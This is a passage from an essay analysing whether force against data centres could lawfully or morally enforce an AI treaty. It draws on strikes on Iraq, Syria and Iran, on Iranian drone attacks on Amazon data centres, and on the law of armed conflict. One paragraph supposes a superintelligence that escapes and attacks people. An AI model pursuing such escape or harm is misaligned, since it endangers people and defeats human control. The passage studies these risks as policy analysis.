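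Dunlap disagreed, arguing that an Iranian nuclear weapon would be so destructive, and the chance to prevent it so brief, that the threat was imminent in the modern sense. He quoted Rubio's warning that within a year or a year and a half Iran would have too many missiles and drones for anyone to stop it, and noted that its air defences were still weak from the previous summer. Weak air defences make an attack safer for the pilots and perhaps more accurate, but any country would rather fight a rival before it rearms. If that preference were enough to establish a "last window", governments could claim one whenever a hostile neighbour ordered new missiles.

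Rubio also argued that the United States had to strike first because Israel was going to attack Iran, and Iran would then retaliate against American forces. Eliav Lieblich examines this argument in Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026). Ordinary pre-emption requires predicting what one government will do. Here the United States had to predict both that Israel would attack and that Iran would respond against Americans. Lieblich doubts that the law should ever allow this, and thinks the claim fails anyway because the United States and Israel had planned the attack together. A state that helps create a danger must stop contributing to it before it can plead self-defence.

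### Iran and the argument from a war already under way

In April 2026 the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, published the government's fullest defence of the war, *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), which the Jewish Virtual Library reproduces. He wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". He argued that the February fighting was a new round of a conflict that had begun by June 2025 at the latest, and that because neither side had ended it, the United States did not have to show that a fresh attack was coming.

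The law professors Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie had already made this argument for Israel in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Israel's attack on Iran's nuclear weapons program is fully justified* (2025). They dated the war from April 2024 at the latest, when Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. They argued that a country at war may attack its enemy's most dangerous weapons when it suits it best, without waiting for the next salvo. The last-chance argument was their fallback for readers who did not accept that a war existed. Dunlap treats the two arguments as independent and thinks either would be enough.

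Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, both Israeli law professors, argued more cautiously in *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (Just Security, 2025). They agreed with critics that international law contains no right of preventive self-defence and that the Osirak strike was therefore unlawful. They defended the attack of June 2025 as an escalation within a war that Iran was already waging through armed groups such as Hezbollah and the Houthis, but wrote that each major escalation must still be necessary and proportionate. Rubinstein denied that a state has to keep reassessing necessity and proportionality once a war has begun.

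Finucane thinks the approach confuses two bodies of law. One governs how armies must behave once an armed conflict exists, and it takes very little to trigger; on some accounts the capture of a single soldier is enough. The other governs whether a state may use force at all. He points out that Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but nobody would say that this made Russia's 2022 invasion lawful. He also quotes President Trump's announcement in June 2025 that the war had come to an "Official END". The speech Rubinstein relied on, by an earlier legal adviser, Brian Egan, was about armed groups. Egan said only that a state need not reassess imminence before each action, and did not mention dropping necessity and proportionality.

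Finucane is right about Rubinstein's version. Cohen and Shany's version is easier to defend because it keeps the limits on force, but it depends on the fighting being continuous. By March 2026 they doubted this themselves, writing in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* that the ceasefires and the damage to Iran's programme had made Israel's case harder, and that the separate American case was weaker still.

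Governments were less critical of the attack than lawyers were. Canada and Australia supported it within hours. Spain and Italy said it was illegal, China and Russia condemned it, and Germany's chancellor said that classifying it under international law would have little effect. The Security Council could not condemn the attack as it had condemned the strike on Osirak, because the United States could veto the resolution. On 11 March the Council adopted *Resolution 2817 (2026)*, which dealt with Iran's missile and drone attacks on its Gulf neighbours.

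The legal arguments over the June 2025 strike on Iran give little support to Yudkowsky and Soares, who cite the strike as a precedent for bombing a data centre. A state outside the treaty would probably be at peace with the coalition, so the coalition could not argue that it was acting within an existing war. It would have to argue that an attack was imminent. The American government chose not to rest its case on imminence, even though Iran had fired missiles at an American ally.

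### When the operators intend no harm

Everyone who defended the strikes on Iran relied on evidence that it meant harm. Rubinstein did add a footnote that comes close to the principle a coalition would need, arguing that the last effective chance to prevent a nuclear attack may come before an enemy has the bomb. But he limited it to "a self-avowedly hostile actor" or a rogue regime. The mistaken holdout that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind may expect its AI to cure diseases and make the country rich. (If it planned to use superintelligence to disarm its rivals, and the coalition could prove this, the dispute would look much more like the one over Iran.)

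The *Oil Platforms* case of 2003 is the closest the ICJ has come to deciding whether an armed attack requires hostile intent. During the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s, a missile hit an American-flagged tanker and a mine damaged an American warship. The United States responded by destroying several Iranian oil platforms. The court held that this was not lawful self-defence, chiefly because the United States had not proved that Iran was responsible. It also observed that nobody had shown that certain mines were meant specifically for American ships. In the earlier *Nicaragua* case, the court had found it hard to classify some border raids without knowing the motives behind them.

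These remarks suggest that intent matters but do not settle the question. William Taft, then the State Department's legal adviser, objected in 2004 that a victim should not have to prove an attacker meant to harm it in particular. His objection seems right for mines, since someone who scatters them in a shipping lane means to sink somebody's ship, but it does not follow that a state can commit an armed attack without meaning to hurt anyone.

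The *Tallinn Manual* offers better support for a coalition. Its experts considered a state that spies on another's computers and unexpectedly wrecks vital infrastructure. Most of them thought this could be an armed attack, because only scale and effects mattered. They warned, though, that the victim would find it hard to show that a forcible response was necessary. The spies had also deliberately broken into another country's systems, and the damage had already happened. A training run is aimed at no one, and a coalition would be striking before the run had any effect abroad.

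States do not usually treat accidents as attacks. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada asked for about C$6 million towards the clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid half. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. Nobody was hurt, and Pakistan demanded a joint investigation. Neither incident approached the scale of the catastrophe that supporters of a ban fear, but both involved physical intrusions by military equipment, and the victims responded with claims and protests.

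Some supporters of a ban might answer that the hostile intent would belong to the machine. A superintelligence that set out to kill people would be attacking them, whatever its makers had wanted, and many governments already accept self-defence against attackers that are not states. This argument could justify force against an AI that had escaped and begun to do damage. It does not justify force before the training run ends, when the machine does not yet exist and nobody knows what it would try to do. To strike then, the coalition would have to make the kind of double forecast that Lieblich criticised, first that the project would produce a superintelligence and then that the superintelligence would attack people.

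Bethlehem's factors give a mixed result. The scale of the possible harm favours a strike, as does the lack of a later chance to act if the model can spread. But there is no pattern of armed activity, and experts dispute the probability of harm. The factors also apply to an anticipated "armed attack", so a coalition cannot use them to prove that an accident is one.

A coalition that met this requirement would also have to show that force was necessary. Lederman notes that a state may not use force against a private group abroad if the host government is willing and able to deal with the threat, so a coalition worried about a company's data centre would first have to ask the government to close it. A refusal would remove that obstacle, but Finucane points out that failed negotiations do not create a right of self-defence where no attack was coming.

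Proportionality is hard to apply when the danger is the death of everyone on Earth, because almost any number of deaths in the strike will seem small by comparison. The useful limit is the amount of force needed to stop the project. Cutting off the cooling system might stay within that limit, but a bombing campaign against the government would not. Rubinstein would allow more, because he thinks a state facing repeated attacks may use enough force to end the conflict decisively. On that approach, a coalition might claim a right to overthrow a government that kept rebuilding its clusters, although MIRI's draft forbids this.

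### Whether the law should cover unintended catastrophe

The best case for extending self-defence begins with its purpose. States kept the right in 1945 so that nobody would have to accept destruction while waiting for the Security Council. As Tsagourias puts it, adapting an old phrase, international law "is not a suicide pact". Whether the cause is malice or a mistake makes no difference to the people who would die. A government may shoot down a missile without asking whether someone launched it by accident, so on this view it should also be able to disable a machine that is about to kill its population.

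Shany and Cohen describe an older, broader doctrine, the right of self-preservation. Many nineteenth-century jurists recognised this right, which allowed a state to do almost anything its survival required, including invading a neighbour that had done it no wrong. Most lawyers believe the Charter abolished it. Shany and Cohen suggest that it may be returning in practice because the Security Council has failed to deal with threats to states' existence. They call this "highly problematic" and would prefer the Council to act before such threats mature.

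A much narrower rule could apply only to a danger of death on a global scale, require independent scientists to find the danger highly probable, and permit force only against equipment and only at the last opportunity. It would not have permitted the war that the Office of Legal Counsel approved in 2002. It would probably also not permit force against superintelligence projects at present, because no body of scientists has agreed that a particular project is likely to kill everyone.

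Without a standard of this kind, the extension would cover almost any technology that somebody sincerely fears. A low-lying island state could claim that foreign coal plants threatened its existence. Governments could justify bombing laboratories that study dangerous viruses, or a neighbour's nuclear reactors. In 2008 a few people went to court to stop the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, because they believed it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The severity of the claimed danger cannot separate the serious cases from the rest, because anyone can imagine an enormous danger and claim that it exists.

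Every state would also have this right if fear of an accident were enough to justify self-defence. American companies train the most capable models today, and no treaty restrains them, so a government persuaded by Yudkowsky's argument could claim a right to bomb data centres in Virginia now. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General to study new threats considered preventive force and concluded that "allowing one to so act is to allow all". It advised states with good evidence to take that evidence to the Security Council.

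If a coalition announces that it will bomb a facility, the government it threatens could point to a planned armed attack. On either reading of imminence, that government would then have a stronger claim to strike first than the coalition had. A rule meant to prevent an accident could therefore give both sides a legal argument for starting a war.

Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), a reply to Shany and Cohen, makes a similar objection to self-preservation in general. It expresses doubt that even the states that attacked Iran would accept such a rule if others applied it to them, and argues that the rule would benefit only the few countries able to fight far from home. It also points out that neither the United States nor Israel sought the support of the Security Council or the General Assembly.

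A coalition might still decide to strike and admit that it was breaking the law. Defenders of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 called it "illegal but legitimate" because they believed it was preventing atrocities in Kosovo. The reply accepts neither that label nor self-preservation as a justification for the attack on Iran. But it considers it plausible that the General Assembly could support the use of force when a veto blocks the Security Council, a view most lawyers do not share. A coalition confident of the danger could at least present its evidence to the Assembly and seek a vote before sending aircraft.

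## What past strikes and threats achieved

Israel's strike on Osirak and the American strike on Iran in June 2025, which Yudkowsky has cited as precedents, wrecked the buildings they targeted. Scholars still disagree about whether the Osirak strike kept Iraq from getting a bomb or pushed it towards one, and inspectors have not been able to find out what happened to Iran's highly enriched uranium since the American strike.

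### Iraq, 1981

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built research reactor outside Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969, and its reactors were open to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Israel struck before the reactor started up, so the bombing spread no dangerous radiation.

Many American officials later praised the raid. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the pilots for making his job easier, and Colin Powell and Donald Rumsfeld also thought the raid had worked. They believed that the reactor would have given Iraq plutonium, and that without the raid Saddam Hussein might have had a bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990.

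The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reached nearly the opposite conclusion after studying Iraqi sources. She found that the nuclear programme had been drifting before 1981, and that the raid led Saddam to pursue a bomb seriously. He released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention to run a secret uranium enrichment programme, which needed no reactor. By a commonly cited count, its staff grew from about 400 to 7,000. When the Gulf War interrupted the work in 1991, Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

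Another political scientist, Dan Reiter, argues that Osirak was never much of a danger. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and French technicians and IAEA inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt to misuse it. The attack also left the French reactor fuel intact, and in 1990 Iraq started a crash program to make a bomb from it.

The raid's defenders point out that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. But the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's secret programme, which the raid had helped to start. Braut-Hegghammer has the better evidence about what Iraq was doing in 1981. Nobody can know whether Saddam, who was already at war with Iran, would have ordered a secret programme a few years later anyway. The raid clearly made Iraq harder to watch, since inspectors kept visiting its declared sites through the 1980s and missed the secret ones.

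### Syria, 2007

Israel's second raid on a reactor, on 6 September 2007, had a better result. Its aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert near the Euphrates, that American intelligence identified as a reactor built with North Korean help. Syria had been a party to the NPT since 1969 but had not declared the site. Press reports mentioned North Korean deaths, but nobody has confirmed them.

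Syria denied that the building was a reactor and cleared the wreckage. The IAEA found traces of uranium there and concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor. According to 19FortyFive, a defence commentary site, the reactor was nearly operational, and nobody found plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Syria apparently never rebuilt it.

Syria depended on a foreign supplier for a single large plant, which it could not easily replace, and after 2011 it was fighting a civil war. Iraq, by contrast, had its own scientists and plenty of oil money. Israel also kept quiet about the raid until 2018, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate. MIRI's Article XII would rule out such silence because it requires the attacker to publish its reasons.

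### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970. Over twelve days in June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and its nuclear complex at Isfahan. Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. Iranian officials counted about 1,060 dead, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* describes the damage as extensive and in many cases catastrophic. The institute, an American research group, estimated that the attacks knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, all that Iran had installed at the three sites, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

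Iran's highly enriched uranium probably survived the bombing. When the strikes began, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. According to Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*, most of it is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, which Iran could move without heavy equipment. Experts believe much of the stock is in tunnels at Isfahan, and American intelligence agencies reportedly think Iranians can still reach it through a narrow opening.

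EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish the size, form or location of Iran's uranium stockpile. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reported in November that Iran had not let inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

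On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the war began that day and the bombing stopped the inspection. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

Iran blames the attackers for the lack of inspections. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argues in Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that holding Iran responsible reverses cause and effect. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster, but Najafi has a point, because the IAEA withdrew its inspectors in June 2025 for their safety. That withdrawal does not explain why Iran has refused inspections since. The United States, Britain, France and Germany note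 that, according to the IAEA's head, no technical obstacle keeps inspectors away. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years.

The second war, which began on 28 February 2026, was far deadlier and did less damage to the nuclear programme. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The UN's humanitarian office has counted 3,375 deaths in Iran, and the rights group Hengaw 7,650. Across the region, including a linked war in Lebanon, at least 9,000 people have died. Satellite images described by The Jerusalem Post show little new damage to the enrichment plants. The attackers concentrated on sites where Iran might turn enriched uranium into a weapon, and on its conventional forces.

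*US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (Reuters, 2026) gives American intelligence estimates of how long Iran would need to build a bomb if it decided to. The estimate was three to six months before June 2025 and nine months to a year after the June strikes, which suggests the strikes added about six months. By May 2026, the second war had not changed the estimate.

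That understates the effect in one way, because Iran had not decided to build a bomb in 2025 and would still face the longer delay if it decided to build one now. In August 2026 satellite images showed no sign that it had resumed enrichment. But the estimates are now less certain, because they rest on guesses about a stockpile that inspectors used to measure. Ynetnews quotes James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks Iran could probably produce a bomb in less than a year, and perhaps substantially less.

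A truce began in April. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) describes a June memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium in return for a sanctions waiver. Fighting resumed in July. By early December, talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

Iran remains a party to the NPT, though some of its politicians want to leave. In September a member of parliament submitted an urgent bill to withdraw, arguing that after two attacks membership had brought Iran only harm (Press TV, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026). Another member, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, said that higher officials had ruled out withdrawal. He thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon (Vetogate, *مقترح برلماني إيراني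 للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية*, 2026). Members were still debating withdrawal in mid-November (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026).

### Strikes that governments considered and dropped

In July 1963 the American diplomat Averell Harriman was in Moscow to negotiate a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. President John F. Kennedy told him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. China denounced the test ban and never joined it. This is probably the closest any government has come to what Yudkowsky proposes, because one great power asked another about using force against a dangerous outsider while the two were negotiating a treaty.

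American officials again considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1964. Some argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power much and that an attack would only delay it. In September President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later. American analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium, but the test showed that it used enriched uranium. If the United States had bombed the suspected plutonium plant, it would have missed the plant that enriched the uranium.

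India studied a possible attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the early 1980s. Neither country belonged to the NPT. Pakistan reportedly warned that it would respond by bombing India's nuclear complex at Trombay, next to Bombay. India held back, and in 1988 the two governments agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They still exchange lists of those facilities every January. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

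In 1994 the Clinton administration planned an attack on the reactor at Yongbyon, in North Korea, which was still a party to the NPT. William Perry, the defence secretary, expected the strike to succeed but worried that it might start a war, which American commanders thought could kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first 90 days. Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang that June and helped restart talks. Under an agreement signed in October, North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years. The agreement collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in 2006.

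The freeze lasted longer than the delay the strikes on Iran appear to have caused, and it involved no deaths. But it eventually failed, and North Korea used the time to work on other things.

### Which programmes governments attack

| Country | Status under the NPT during its programme | Did another state bomb it to stop the programme? | Nuclear weapons today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Party | Yes, in 1981 and again in the 1991 Gulf War | No |
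| Syria | Party | Yes, in 2007 | No |
| Iran | Party | Yes, in 2025 and 2026 | No |
| North Korea | Party until its disputed withdrawal in 2003 | No, though the United States planned to | Yes |
| China | Built its first bomb before the treaty existed | No, though the United States considered it | Yes |
| Pakistan | Non-party | No, though India considered it | Yes |
| India | Non-party | No | Yes |
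| Israel | Non-party | No | Yes |

Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's nuclear site at Dimona in 1991, and Iran struck the town during the 2026 war, but both attacks came decades after Israel acquired nuclear weapons.

The best-known strikes hit countries that had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, while India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it and nobody bombed them for it. Membership probably didn't cause the attacks, though a government deciding whether to join an AI treaty might conclude that joining makes an attack more likely. Iraq, Syria and Iran were also enemies of Israel, which carried out or began all three campaigns. Pakistan was useful to the United States in the 1980s because it was supplying the Afghan rebels.

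None of the bombed countries in the table has nuclear weapons, but this doesn't establish that bombing works. South Korea, Taiwan and Libya also gave up nuclear weapons programmes, and nobody bombed their facilities to stop them.

Two American political scientists, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, used statistics to study what leads governments to attack nuclear programmes. They write in Good Authority that they began after Israel's 2007 raid and collected every known strike on a nuclear programme since 1941, along with every case in which a government seriously considered a strike but held back. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions when states attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Many of these attacks, such as the Allied raids on German facilities in the Second World War, were part of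 wars already under way.

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, analysed the cases up to 2000 and found that a state was more likely to attack, or consider attacking, another country's nuclear programme when it had recently fought that country, when that country was an autocracy, and when the two had very different foreign policies. The estimated effect of past violent conflict was 2.845 on the model's scale, with a standard error of 1.006. The estimate is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A later team reran the analysis and got the same numbers.

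Fuhrmann and Kreps did not find that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. This is hard to reconcile with Kahuta and Yongbyon, where fear of retaliation seems to have mattered a great deal. The data include so few attacks that an average can easily hide such cases. The main finding is a problem for an AI treaty that relies on force, because if governments follow the same pattern, they will attack the data centres of countries they already fear and tolerate those of their friends, even when the danger is the same.

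### How much time strikes gain

Kreps and Fuhrmann's second study, published in 2011, examined whether attacks slow a programme by comparing its progress with how it might have gone without the attack. Carpenter and Grufman (2011), in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don’t have to*, quote from the study's summary, which rejects both the view that strikes never work and the larger claims of their supporters. The two peacetime raids, on Osirak and al-Kibar, gave some evidence of a modest delay. Wartime attacks were less successful, because bombers often missed or planners did not know where the important facilities were.

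Reiter, who reviewed attacks on nuclear, biological and chemical programmes, was more doubtful still. He concluded that the attacks had generally done little to delay the programmes, and that diplomacy and inspections had a better record. The disagreement is partly about Osirak, and neither side has many other cases to draw on. Every estimate of delay also depends on a guess about what the target government would have done without the attack.

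Kreps and Fuhrmann observed that the strikes that gained time came well before the danger was imminent, when the target had one or two vulnerable plants and little expertise. These strikes are also the hardest to defend in law. A coalition that waited until a strike was easier to justify would be more likely to face a programme spread across several sites. Interpreting imminence as the last chance to act doesn't remove this problem, since a government that waits for its last chance gives the other side time to prepare.

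### Syria and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Syria in 2013 is the closest case of a threat of force bringing an outside state into a treaty. Syria had stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention and kept a large stock of nerve agents and mustard gas. On 21 August, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, outside Damascus. The American government put the death toll at 1,429, though other counts were lower. President Barack Obama said he had decided to strike Syria in response, but would first ask Congress for approval, which he looked unlikely to get.

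On 9 September Russia proposed that Syria hand over its chemical weapons instead. Assad agreed, and five days later his government acceded to the convention. The Security Council endorsed the arrangement on 27 September. Inspectors and several navies then removed about 1,300 tonnes of material, and the last of the declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014.

No air campaign could have achieved this. American planners had worried that bombing the depots would release gas over the people nearby or leave the chemicals for looters. Syria could have argued that its consent to the treaty was void because an unlawful threat had forced it to accede, but it never did.

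Syria also violated the Chemical Weapons Convention. Investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the convention, found that Syrian forces had dropped chlorine on towns in 2014 and 2015. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed about 90 people in Khan Shaykhun, and the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base used for the attack. A year later a chlorine attack killed 43 people in Douma, and the United States, Britain and France bombed three more sites. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After Assad fell in December 2024, the organisation said there might be more than a hundred sites linked to chemical weapons, many more than he had declared.

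Obama's threat led Syria to give up most of its chemical stockpile within a year, which is more than the strikes on Iran have achieved. But Obama made the threat because Syria had used the weapons, not because it possessed them or had stayed outside a treaty. Russia, Assad's ally, could also arrange a deal, and Assad could give up most of his sarin and still hope to win the civil war. A government that thought its future depended on superintelligence would find it harder to give up its chips. It could also hide a copy of a model more easily than Assad hid his remaining chemicals.

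### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

No state is known to have deliberately attacked a commercial data centre in a war before 2026. On 1 March, the day after the American and Israeli attack on Iran began, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, apparently when a drone struck nearby. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* describes a devastating fire, power cuts, and further damage while firefighters put out the blaze.

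Banking and food-delivery apps stopped working for people in the Emirates, and Amazon urged its customers to back up their data in other regions. Service was still not back to normal eleven days later. A Shahed drone costs tens of thousands of dollars and carries a fairly small warhead, so a coalition could put a large data centre out of action. The attack also showed that an attacker may know little about who depends on the building.

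Iranian state television claimed that the attacks were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy forces. There is no public evidence that any army was using them. Moffet and Travers report in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March. It is unclear which centres they hit or what those centres were doing.

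### What the law of war allows an attacker to hit

Even a coalition with a perfect claim of self-defence would have to obey the law of armed conflict, which binds both sides equally, whoever started the war.

An attacker may target an object only if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" and its destruction offers "a definite military advantage". All other objects are civilian. An object can qualify through its current or intended future use, but Just Security explains that speculation about future use is not enough. In case of doubt, the attacker must treat the object as civilian, so Iran could not lawfully bomb a data centre if it was unsure whether the centre met this test.

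This creates a difficulty for strikes on AI projects. Suppose a company in a non-party is training a model to design medicines, and the coalition fears that it will produce superintelligence by accident. The company's computing cluster contributes nothing to any army, so on the ordinary reading it is a civilian object, and bombing it is unlawful even if the coalition was entitled to use force in self-defence. The United States reads the rule more broadly and counts industries that sustain a war as military objectives, but a medical project does not do that either. The coalition would have a much better case for striking a government laboratory that intended to give its model to the armed forces.

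Most large data centres have many customers, and lawyers disagree about how the law applies to a strike on a centre when one of those customers is an army. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building becomes a military target, so the attacker does not have to count the loss of civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count that loss, and must call off the strike if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. The attacker must also use a less destructive method if one is feasible, which might be a cyber operation against particular servers.

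Moffet and Travers go further and argue that bombing a shared data centre is likely to be indiscriminate, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. They consider the Iranian attacks probable war crimes. But Just Security concludes that the attacks were unlawful if the centres had no military role, and that too little is public to judge the attacks if the centres had one. That seems right, since the answer depends on facts that only the armies and Amazon have.

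An attacker must also consider foreseeable harm outside the building. If patients would die because a strike shut down a hospital's systems, those deaths count. People losing access to their bank accounts for a few days probably would not count, unless it left them without food. Such effects are hard to predict because cloud companies rarely disclose which services run where. Governments are supposed to make this easier by keeping military computing away from civilian computing as far as they can. A government that feared a strike on its AI project might instead put the cluster in the same building as hospital records. That would break its duty, but the coalition would still have to consider the patients.

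Article 56 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions gives special protection to dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. With narrow exceptions, parties to the protocol may not attack these sites, even when they are military targets, if the attack could release water or radiation and cause severe civilian losses. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the protocol, though customary law also requires particular care with such sites.

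The list does not include research reactors, enrichment plants, chemical depots or laboratories that store viruses, so only the general rules on civilian harm protect the people living near them. It does not include data centres either, but it could limit how a coalition attacked one. MIRI's draft lets parties disable the power supply, and some large data centres get their electricity from nuclear stations. In those cases, a coalition would have to cut the power line without attacking the station.

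Even damage to a nuclear plant's electrical equipment carries some danger. On 17 May 2026 a drone damaged such equipment at the Barakah plant in the Emirates, which then needed emergency diesel generators. Radiation levels stayed normal and nobody was hurt, but the IAEA (2026) called the incident a serious compromise of safety. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said an attack on any nuclear facility was "unacceptable, a no-go, taboo".

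### What a strike on a data centre would leave intact

Bombing a data centre would destroy chips, cooling equipment and any data stored only there, but not necessarily the model. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion numbers take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Developers also save copies during training so they can restart after a fault, and they can keep those copies anywhere. Cloud companies routinely spread data across several sites for the same reason, so destroying one centre may gain an attacker little, according to Just Security.

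Some operators don't make backups. Moffet and Travers describe a 2021 fire at a data centre in Strasbourg that knocked out 3.6 million web pages, and some of its customers lost their data for good. But a government that had read a public threat to bomb its cluster would have strong reason to keep copies elsewhere.

Suppose a strike destroyed the hidden cluster of 1,000 chips halfway through its 12-day training run, and the operators had saved the half-trained model at another site. They would need six more days to finish with 1,000 replacement chips, or about two months with 100. The delay depends mostly on how quickly the holdout can get more chips, so a strike would gain much more time if export controls were working. If the run had already finished, a strike would only make the model harder to use, because the operators could run it on far fewer chips than they needed to train it.

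The code, the training data and the people would probably survive too. Speaking of Israel's killing of Iranian nuclear scientists, David Albright, who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". He thought the killings had made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. Under the law of war, civilian scientists are not lawful targets unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and most lawyers do not think laboratory research qualifies. AI researchers at a private company would have at least as strong a claim to protection, and so would the technicians and guards on duty during a strike.

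## Whether it can be right to attack people who intend no harm

An act can be illegal and still be right, so a coalition with no good legal claim of self-defence might have a moral case for bombing a data centre. The case is harder to make than the case for resisting an invasion, because the people in the building may be trying to cure diseases. It needs five premises:

1. People may defend themselves against a grave risk that they did not accept.
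2. A state's refusal to sign a treaty gives it no right to impose such a risk on others.
3. The people who build and run the facility are responsible for the risk, even if they wish nobody harm.
4. Everyone the strike would kill has either lost the right not to be harmed or belongs to a group so small that the lives saved outweigh theirs.
5. The attackers are entitled to act.

If all five hold, the facility really is deadly and nothing milder would stop it, then the coalition may strike.

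A smaller, hypothetical dispute makes the premises easier to test. A village in the hills builds a dam to give itself electricity. Its engineers have surveyed the rock and call the dam safe. Engineers from the town downstream have read the same survey and expect the dam to burst soon after the reservoir fills, drowning the whole town. The village never joined the valley's agreement on dams, and no court or police force has authority over both places. Next week's rains will fill the reservoir, and after that nobody could breach the dam without flooding the town. The town has dynamite, but a watchman sleeps in a hut on the dam and a family lives just below it.

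### Risks that nobody accepted

The town can act in self-defence even though the flood is still days away, if delay is the only objection. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, points out that all defence is against future harm, since nobody can fend off a blow that has already landed. He imagines a patient who will be completely paralysed in a week. An old enemy has written a plan in his diary to kill the patient once the paralysis sets in. The police don't believe the story, and the enemy can reach the only hospital able to keep the patient alive. McMahan thinks it is permissible for the patient to kill the enemy now.

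The first premise can't cover every risk that people haven't accepted. Drivers, airlines and chemical factories endanger strangers every day without asking them, and if that were enough to justify force, it would justify attacking all of them. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky separates these cases by who gets hurt. If a product endangers only willing customers, he leaves the matter to them and the company. If it harms bystanders, he leaves it to local law, and if it kills people on the other side of the planet, he leaves it to treaties. This explains why foreign governments should have a say over superintelligence, but not how large the risk must be before they may use force.

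Everyday risks are also easier to accept because people share the benefits and can claim compensation. Most pedestrians also drive, and airlines carry insurance. After a catastrophe that killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Some supporters of a ban conclude that a developer would have to obtain everyone's consent by paying them in advance for the danger. The town could demand the same from the village, which might then be unable to afford the dam.

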